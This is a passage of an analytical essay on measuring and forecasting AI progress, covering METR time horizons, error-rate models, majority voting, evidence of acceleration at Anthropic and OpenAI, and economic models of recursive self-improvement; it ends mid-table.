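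Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this gain of 426 minutes would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which would be very strange. Any exponential produces this result, since each doubling adds as much as everything before it. The raw score rose by about 8 points between the two models.

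The logistic fit can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When someone edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed, its 50% horizon fell by about 25%. Perfect scores on the short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from how long humans take on harder tasks. In studies of mental tests, the time people need tends to grow by a constant factor with each step of difficulty, and a more able person takes a constant fraction of a less able person's time. For example, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors at tasks from maintaining METR's code. If each step of difficulty doubles the human time, an AI that masters one more step every four months will double its time horizon every four months.

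This seems right as an account of where the curve comes from, but it doesn't make hours an arbitrary unit. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so someone deciding whether to hire has a reason to care about hours that doesn't apply to index points. Lewis finds this defence only partly successful. Being able to do an eight-hour task isn't the same as being able to do a day's work, and the horizon is only loosely related to a model's value. METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity from about −20% to +20% while the horizon rose from about one hour to five.

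A reader of the essay replied that the index and the horizon express the same thing in different units, and that linear progress on a scale like the ECI is exponential improvement. This is correct if "improvement" refers to the odds of success. With β at 0.6, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of completing any given task by 1.8, so a straight line in log h means that the odds grow exponentially. But the odds of passing a test aren't the same as capability. Another reader liked revenue as a measure, then noted that on its current trend Anthropic's would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years, so extending an exponential isn't safe even in a unit that everybody understands.

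Lewis's argument does not affect forecasts of when a model will reach a particular horizon. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in seven or eight months and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in 20 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, these would take about 15 and 39 months. A different vertical axis would change the curve's shape but not these dates. But we can't infer from the curve that AI is gaining more capability each year than it did the year before, because nobody has a scale on which equal distances represent equal amounts of capability.

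Equal multiples of human time don't represent equal steps of difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without making that assumption. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that improved steadily would get through the first range quickly and then seem to slow down, even on a logarithmic axis.

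### Small errors and long tasks

There is another way to get very long horizons from small improvements. Under the p^L formula described earlier, where p is the chance of getting each step right, the length of task that a model completes half the time is

L = ln 0.5 / ln p,

which is close to 0.69/(1 − p) when mistakes are rare. This gives the 69 and 693 steps mentioned earlier for accuracies of 99% and 99.9%, and 6,931 steps for 99.99%.

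L grows without limit as p approaches 1, just as the neutron level in a pile does as k approaches 1, although k can exceed 1 and p can't. How the horizon grows depends on how the error rate, 1 − p, changes over time. If the error rate halves every four months, the horizon doubles every four months and is finite at every date. If the error rate falls to zero in a straight line, the horizon grows like the earlier example of 1/(T − t), with ever shorter doubling times, and becomes infinite at time T. A smooth change in p can therefore make the horizon infinite at a finite date, but only if the model stops making mistakes altogether.

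Toby Ord applied the constant-error model to METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If the chance of failure is the same in every minute of a task, the success rate falls exponentially with the task's length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Ord found that this model fitted the agents' results fairly well. Human success fell more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because people notice and correct their mistakes.

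A single error rate can't describe all tasks, though, because the rate must vary a great deal even between tasks of the same length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, all six attempts at a task would succeed only 1.6% of the time.

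This variation may also explain METR's curve. Suppose each task has its own constant error rate, and that these rates follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a few high ones. Averaging over the tasks gives a success rate of exactly 1/(1 + t/h). That is METR's formula with β equal to 0.69, not far from the measured average of 0.6. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, the three versions imply these horizons at higher reliability:

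| Success rate | Same error rate for every task | Error rates vary between tasks | METR's curve with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds | 18 seconds |

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, which is closer to the ratio from METR's curve (5.0) than to the ratio from a single error rate (3.1). The last row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

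The error rate can also change during a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested this by giving models the plan and all the facts they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

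Long tasks are much harder to complete if a model's error rate rises as it works. If the chance of a mistake grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, the length of task the model can complete grows with the square root of the improvement in its error rate. Making mistakes ten times rarer then lengthens the task only 3.2-fold. By contrast, a model that corrects 90% of its errors can complete tasks ten times as long as one that corrects none, and raising that share to 95% doubles the length.

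### A critical value created by voting

So far, p has had no special value below 1, but voting creates one. Suppose a model answers the same question repeatedly, each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same. Voting stops as soon as one answer leads by d votes.

To find the chance that the right answer wins, take any sequence of votes in which it does, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winning sequence has d more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^d times as likely as its mirror image. This is true of every pair, so the odds that the right answer wins are also (p/(1 − p))^d. As a probability, that is

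1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

| Chance that one answer is right | Lead of 1 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 10 | Lead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 49% | 49% | 47% | 40% | 2% |
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Each column is smooth, but the rise gets narrower as the required lead grows. With d = 10, the chance of winning goes from 10% to 90% as p rises from about 0.445 to 0.555, and with d = 100 that range is a tenth as wide. As d goes to infinity, the curve becomes a jump from 0 to 1 at p = 0.5, which no continuous rescaling of p can remove. This is the sharpening that a phase transition requires, with the lead playing the role of the number of parts. The curve is exactly the S-curve from the toy model at the start, with N = d, when plotted against the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

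With 99% accuracy per step, a model can complete a 69-step task half the time. Requiring a lead of three votes at every step raises that length to about 670,000 steps, and a lead of four raises it to 67 million. Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the length by 99, while the number of answers needed per step grows only from about three to four. This makes 50% accuracy per step a real threshold, above which more computation can extend task length almost without limit and below which it makes failure more likely.

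Meyerson and colleagues used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh call to a small language model, threw out answers that were badly formatted or suspiciously long, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. The system completed every move correctly. If we assume 99.8% accuracy per move, the chance of finishing is practically zero without voting and about 99% with a required lead of three votes.

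The experiment shows that an ordinary model can clear a real threshold by a wide margin, but not that the model had a horizon of a million steps on METR's scale. The researchers supplied a known strategy, every move had one right answer, and each call needed only the current position and the previous move. In a software project, deciding what the steps are can be the hardest part, and two correct programs may differ so much that it is hard to count them as votes for the same answer.

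The threshold of 0.5 also depends on all the wrong answers agreeing. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10%, the right one still tends to win, because it only needs more votes than the most common wrong answer. But if a model makes the same mistake 60% of the time, voting will make that mistake almost certain. Since p differs from question to question, a model's average score with voting can rise gradually as individual questions pass their thresholds.

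### Do the horizons hold up in real research?

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most work. METR describes its own as self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks its researchers delegated that would take a person two to four hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports this figure. On METR's usual curve, it implies a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours. METR's suite gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of a working week, which is roughly 17 times as long.

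Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converting ECI scores into METR horizons and comparing them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, was too high by factors of 111 and 114. Naam also put the best models' 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes.

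These ratios are good evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over. They are weaker evidence that the benchmark is wrong, because the two sets of hours may not measure the same thing. METR times contractors who are new to the project. If OpenAI's figures are for researchers who know their project well, the tenfold difference between METR's engineers and its contractors would be enough to explain most of the seventeenfold gap at 50%.

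Naam's post also lists impossible tasks among the objections it received. Some delegated tasks may fail at any length, because the instructions are wrong or the idea can't work. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which on METR's curve cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth. If 20% are, the agent can't reach 80% at any length, so its 80% horizon is zero however good it is. This cutoff comes from choosing 80% as the pass mark, and the 50% horizon would still be positive.

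Task length is also a poor guide to which research tasks agents can do. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for inference (running finished models). On METR's curve, tasks would have to differ sixteenfold in length to produce such a gap.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. A constant difference between contractors' and researchers' hours would lower the horizon without changing its doubling time, as would a constant share of impossible tasks below 20%, so neither can explain the widening gap.

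But OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests faster growth. It rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, a 2.9-fold increase in the odds of success in seven months. With β at 0.6, this is equivalent to the horizon doubling every four months, close to METR's 3.6. The estimate depends heavily on β, which nobody has published for OpenAI's tasks. The doubling time would be two months if β were 0.3 and nearly seven if it were 1.0. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. It will understate progress if they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate progress if they learn to avoid the tasks that agents fail.

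## Has progress jumped or sped up since 2024?

Progress can depart from a trend in two ways. In a level shift, a new model is well above the old trend line, and later models improve from there at the old rate. In a slope change, progress is faster every year after the break than it was before. The two are easy to confuse when only a few models have come out since the break, but they lead to very different forecasts.

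### Counting the years gained

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It lists ten events in the history of technology that clearly produced jumps of more than a century on at least one measure, including the first atomic bomb and the *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship launched in 1858. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. Large jumps do happen, but we can't use these counts to estimate how common they are because AI Impacts went looking for likely cases.

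How many years of progress a jump equals also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. Suppose a quantity rose from 50 to 100 over ten years and then jumped to 400. The jump equals 60 years of progress if the earlier trend was linear, at 5 a year, but only 20 if the quantity was doubling every ten years.

How far a jump in AI time horizons is ahead of trend depends heavily on whether the trend is linear or exponential. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated its horizon at around 40 hours, based on its other scores. A straight line from almost zero in 2019 to 12 hours in 2026 rises by 1.7 hours a year, so the extra 28 hours would take 16 years. With a doubling time of 89 days, the same increase would take five months, two of which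 had already passed. The exponential fits the record far better, so Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of trend on this measure.

### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI fitted a trend to scores up to December 2025 and found that the best score on its capability index, the ECI, rose 90% faster after April 2024 than over roughly the previous two years. The trend in METR's time horizons steepened by 40% in October 2024. Epoch connects both changes with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024, so the April date is about five months too early if reasoning models caused the ECI's speedup.

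The scores behind the analysis give a rough idea of its shape:

| Period | Best model at the start | Best model at the end | Gain in points | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 – May 2024 | GPT-4 (125.8) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.3) | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| May – December 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.3) | o1 (142.3) | 10.0 | 17.6 |
| December 2024 – November 2025 | o1 (142.3) | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 11.7 | 12.7 |

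The pace more than tripled while the first reasoning models came out, then settled at a little over twice the original rate. This looks like a jump followed by faster progress, but it is based on only four models. Epoch puts GPT-4's score between 114.6 and 132.7. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, the first period's rate would have been about 15 points a year, and there would be no lasting acceleration.

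Epoch AI ran a more careful test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code. The slowest-growing curve was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Another consisted of two separate straight lines, one fitted to the reasoning models and one to the rest.

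Curves with more adjustable constants tend to fit past data better whether or not they are right, so Epoch judged each curve by its predictions. It fitted the curve to the early data, measured the errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated. It also checked whether leaving out a single model or a block of days would change which curve ranked first.

The two separate lines did best on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate.

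This matters because curves that agree about the past can disagree wildly about the future. Take a quadratic, t + t², and a hyperbola, 40/(5 − t) − 8, with t in years:

| Year | Quadratic | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 32 |
| 5 | 30 | Infinite |

The two curves stay within one point of each other for three years. With a little noise in the measurements, nobody could have told them apart by then, even though only one has a finite end date. Epoch's data cover about four years at most, so its results are good evidence that progress sped up but almost no evidence about whether it is heading for such a date.

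WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these, where models have few attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may be much weaker in work that computers can't check, as with METR's tasks.

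### Could better tests bend the line?

Part of the bend in the ECI could arise because newer benchmarks separate strong models more finely than older ones did. The index gives each benchmark its own steepness, α, to account for this, but α has to be estimated from the models that happen to have been tested. If a new benchmark has a true α of 2, a rise in score from 12% to 88% corresponds to two units of capability. If α is estimated as 1, the same rise counts as four units. If an error like this affected only the newer benchmarks, steady progress would seem to double in speed.

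Epoch's scores are less certain for older models. Its range for GPT-4 is 18 points wide, while its range for GPT-5.1 is about 3, partly because Epoch fixes the very similar GPT-5 at 150. For its mathematics index, Epoch limits how much the estimates of steepness can vary, but 95% of them fall within a factor of ten of the median, a range easily wide enough to allow a twofold error.

Finer tests probably didn't create the whole acceleration, though they could account for some of the gap between the ECI's 90% acceleration and the 40% in METR's time horizons. METR measures difficulty in human working time, so a wrong α for a benchmark doesn't stretch its scale, yet the trend in its horizons also steepened. Epoch also estimated steepness in much the same way for WeirdML and found no bend there.

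There could also be a bias in the other direction. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that indices of this kind may tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and developers train models in response to the latest benchmarks. Nobody seems to have measured the size of either effect.

### Mythos Preview in spring 2026

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, partly from internal benchmarks. In the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line to the scores of eight of its leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, was about 5.8 points above the line, which at that rate put it about five months ahead of trend. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was only 1.0 point above the line, less than a month ahead and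 within the margin of error.

Five months is tiny next to the century-long jumps in AI Impacts' list, but a steeper slope would add to that lead every year. Anthropic's estimates of the new slope depended heavily on where it placed the break:

| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86-fold |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28-fold |

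The larger figure comes mostly from two models released two months apart, and a slope calculated over such a short time reflects release dates more than the pace of research. If Anthropic had finished the same Mythos Preview two months later, the slope after the break would have been about half as steep.

The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview was a larger model. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A developer who moves up a size gets some future progress early, but has to multiply the size again to get another such gain. This would produce a one-time jump in Anthropic's best score and leave models the size of Opus on the old trend line, which is where Opus 4.7 landed.

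But Opus 4.7 is weak evidence against a new slope. Anthropic released it too soon after Mythos Preview for the larger model to have helped much with its development, and a smaller model wouldn't be expected to match Mythos Preview. The jump could also have been chance, or Anthropic catching up with its competitors on the ECI. The faster pace would continue if the jump came from models learning general skills for long tasks, or from AI making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought a larger training run, or chance and catching up, more plausible than either of these explanations.

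Some outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch's own index, but they aren't independent evidence against a jump. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that they only converted Anthropic's AECI figures to Epoch's scale, so they can't confirm or contradict those figures.

### Inside Anthropic

Todd proposed waiting to see whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. By autumn, much more evidence was available. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen staff and studying unreleased models. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

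According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters about as much as the noise in the data. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has become roughly twice as fast, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

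Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single step at Mythos Preview, with no change of pace, no longer explains the results once unreleased models are included. The public models alone could still be explained that way, but the unreleased ones continue along the steeper line, and including the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

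That doesn't rule out a step combined with a smaller change in slope. When dprkay redrew METR's chart, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. Two of the internal models share release dates with public ones and are probably versions of the same models, so the chart contains less independent evidence than it appears to. If the old slope was about 15 points a year, the three accounts predict these gains over the next year:

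| Account | Points gained in the next year |
|---|---|
| One jump, old slope | 15 |
| One jump, slope 1.63 times the old one | 25 |
| No jump, slope 1.9 times the old one | 29 |

The last two would be hard to distinguish even after several more releases. Opus models alone have been rising by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Those lines would soon cross, so dprkay suspects that the smaller models are partly catching up by learning from the larger ones' outputs. Such a gain would end, and extending the Opus line would then give a badly wrong forecast.

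METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems.

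Anthropic had set a doubling of speed as a threshold in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it. The estimate from the scores has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

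### One speed-up or two?

When METR included models from every developer, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A third comes from nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, who looked at each laboratory's best models separately. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it also doubled. Anthropic's doubling shows up in the ordinary ECI without any internal models. Perhaps both companies got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later.

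A made-up example shows how this would look on a chart of the whole industry. Two laboratories start level, one improving by 7 points a year and the other by 8. The first doubles its pace to 14 and takes the lead. Two years later the second doubles its pace to 16 and eventually overtakes. The industry's best score therefore rises by 8 points a year, then 14, then 16. Although both laboratories doubled their pace, the industry's pace doubled only once overall, and the second acceleration barely shows because it is only a change from 14 to 16.

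nostalgebraist's explanation is a serious alternative to METR's, since almost nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 speed-up. It fits the timing and explains the smaller industry-wide figure. It conflicts with METR's view that AI assistance is now the main cause, but METR's grounds for that view are redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's faster pace could still last for years, but there would be less reason to expect another doubling.

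Growth in time horizons has not slowed so far. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that they were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, which makes the slope on a logarithmic axis about twice as steep. The article forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. In November 2026, growth was still about tenfold a year, but the forecast also covers 2027.

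### A much sharper break in the loss

The steepest recent bend is in pretraining loss, which is not a benchmark score. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well 13 successive OpenAI models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own codebase before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

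In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the recent speed-up is mostly a backlog clearing. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use computing power that it had been unable to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the earlier line was too flat and the recent one is too steep, and neither would predict the next few years well. A backlog is a better starting assumption than a permanent sevenfold speed-up, though it would be less plausible if the loss were still falling at the same rate in late 2027.

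The capability indices didn't change slope at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR researchers proposed on 5 December. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model that predicts text better doesn't necessarily gain as much from reasoning at length.

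*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two earlier models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss before reinforcement learning but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, which this kind of loss doesn't measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own curve, makes the same point about what the loss covers. A break in either loss or capability can therefore occur without a break in the other.

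### The index and the puzzle test in autumn 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Within about a week, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2's record.

Gemini 3 Pro had led with 154 a year earlier, so the best score rose by about 20 points in twelve months. Epoch put the average since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The past year was therefore roughly one and a half times as fast, close to METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers. The comparison could easily be off by a few points, because a quarter of the gain came from one step, from 169 to 174, and Epoch re-estimates old scores as it adds new results.

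Progress looks far more dramatic on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Over the same eight months the ECI probably rose by 9 to 14 points, judging from its yearly rates.

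These results are compatible. Suppose that models scored 1% on the puzzles in March and that the logarithm of their odds of success then rose at a constant rate, as it would under Epoch's formula if capability grew steadily. The score would reach 10% in July, 50% in October and 70% in November. Steady growth in capability can therefore produce the whole leap, as long as the puzzles are all of fairly similar difficulty. This calculation doesn't prove that growth was steady, since a sudden advance in September would give the same scores in March and November.

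Benchmark designers want tests that current models fail, so scores on a new benchmark nearly always start close to zero, and any later success looks like a breakthrough. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later.

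## Does AI-driven AI research have a critical point?

METR guesses that AI assistance is now the main reason for Anthropic's faster progress. If so, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and this loop might eventually sustain itself. According to METR's note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into AI research, some for research that needs no people, and some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Feedback already exists, and fully automated research could still slow down if ideas became harder to find. A switch to faster-than-exponential growth would be a qualitative change, and economists have a standard formula for when it happens.

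### The growth law

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the compute needed for a given result, and let R be the amount of research done per year. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a formula from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ.

θ is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more research happens at once, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software, θ × A^(−β) × R^λ.

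Suppose that people do the research and their number grows at a steady rate. Software efficiency A can then grow at a steady rate only if the rising difficulty of ideas exactly offsets the growth in research input R, which requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of R. The growth rate of A divided by that of R is therefore λ/β, which is the returns parameter r. If r is 2, software efficiency doubles twice each time research input doubles.

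Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate of software is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate. Growth is then hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

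This threshold is real, because changing the vertical axis can't remove a finite end date. It also doesn't depend on how we measure software. If we used B = A² instead of A, r would double, but R would grow only as the square root of B, and the two changes cancel. However, the threshold is a value of r rather than an amount of compute or a model size, and training a larger model doesn't by itself change r.

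Software with r below 1 keeps improving forever, though more slowly, whereas a nuclear chain reaction with k below 1 dies out. If β exceeds λ by 0.1, for example, A eventually grows as the tenth power of time.

### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ − β is 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings take 1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + … years, or about 15 years in total. If λ − β is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the total is two years.

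The table shows how many doublings would have happened after a given time, if the first took a year in every case:

| Years | λ − β = −0.1 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| 14 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 40.0 |

Nobody could tell these cases apart in the first two years using today's measurements of AI progress. If r rose slowly from just below 1 to just above it, there would be no visible jump or corner at the crossing.

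As with k in Fermi's pile, knowing r exactly wouldn't be enough to work out how quickly growth would accelerate, because λ − β equals β × (r − 1) and so also depends on β. Suppose r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year. The formula reaches infinity after about 8 years if β is 1, and after about 29 years if β is 0.25.

Some other limit will take effect before software efficiency becomes infinite. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates, with large uncertainty, that software could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient, or about 40 doublings, before reaching physical limits. In the right-hand column, software reaches that point after 14 years, when it is improving 16 times as fast as at the start.

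The speed of growth also depends on training time, which is about three months for a leading model, according to Forethought. If that time never shrank and each new model brought at most one doubling, software could double no more than four times a year, and hyperbolic growth would become exponential. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think there are ways around this delay. For example, better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so they argue that both could get faster as software improves.

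### When people still do part of the work

AI doesn't have to do all the research for the loop to reach its critical point. Suppose AI does a share s of the research, people do the rest, and the two combine so that R is proportional to A^s. The growth rate then varies as A^(sλ−β), and growth accelerates once s × r exceeds 1. With r at 1.2, AI has to do 83% of the research, and with r at 2 it has to do half. If r is below 1, even full automation isn't enough. Under this assumption, a company can cross the threshold by automating more of its research while r stays the same.

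The assumption makes a threshold easier to reach, because it lets extra AI work make up for scarce human work without limit. Suppose instead that a tenth of each project's original time goes to steps only people can do. Projects then can't finish more than ten times as quickly, however fast AI does the rest. Acceleration stops at that limit, and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. There is no threshold until AI can do the remaining steps too.

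*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a similar problem with the software itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times as efficient still wouldn't quite halve the total compute. Some software also has limited room to improve. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already use 50% of its capacity, they can improve by a factor of two at most. The paper calls the result a "growth spurt", in which progress meets the condition for acceleration only for a while.

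The spurt could also be narrow. The loop needs only the abilities that AI research uses, and AI may get better at optimising code much faster than it gets better at work that computers can't check. Software efficiency could then accelerate without economic growth accelerating to match.

### Can researchers replace compute?

AI research also needs compute for experiments. If AI greatly increases the supply of researchers while the number of chips stays fixed, the outcome depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments per researcher. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per researcher.

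Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L in this formula, where γ is the weight on compute:

research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

With equal weights and fixed compute, increasing the supply of labour has these effects:

| Increase in labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
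|---|---|---|---|
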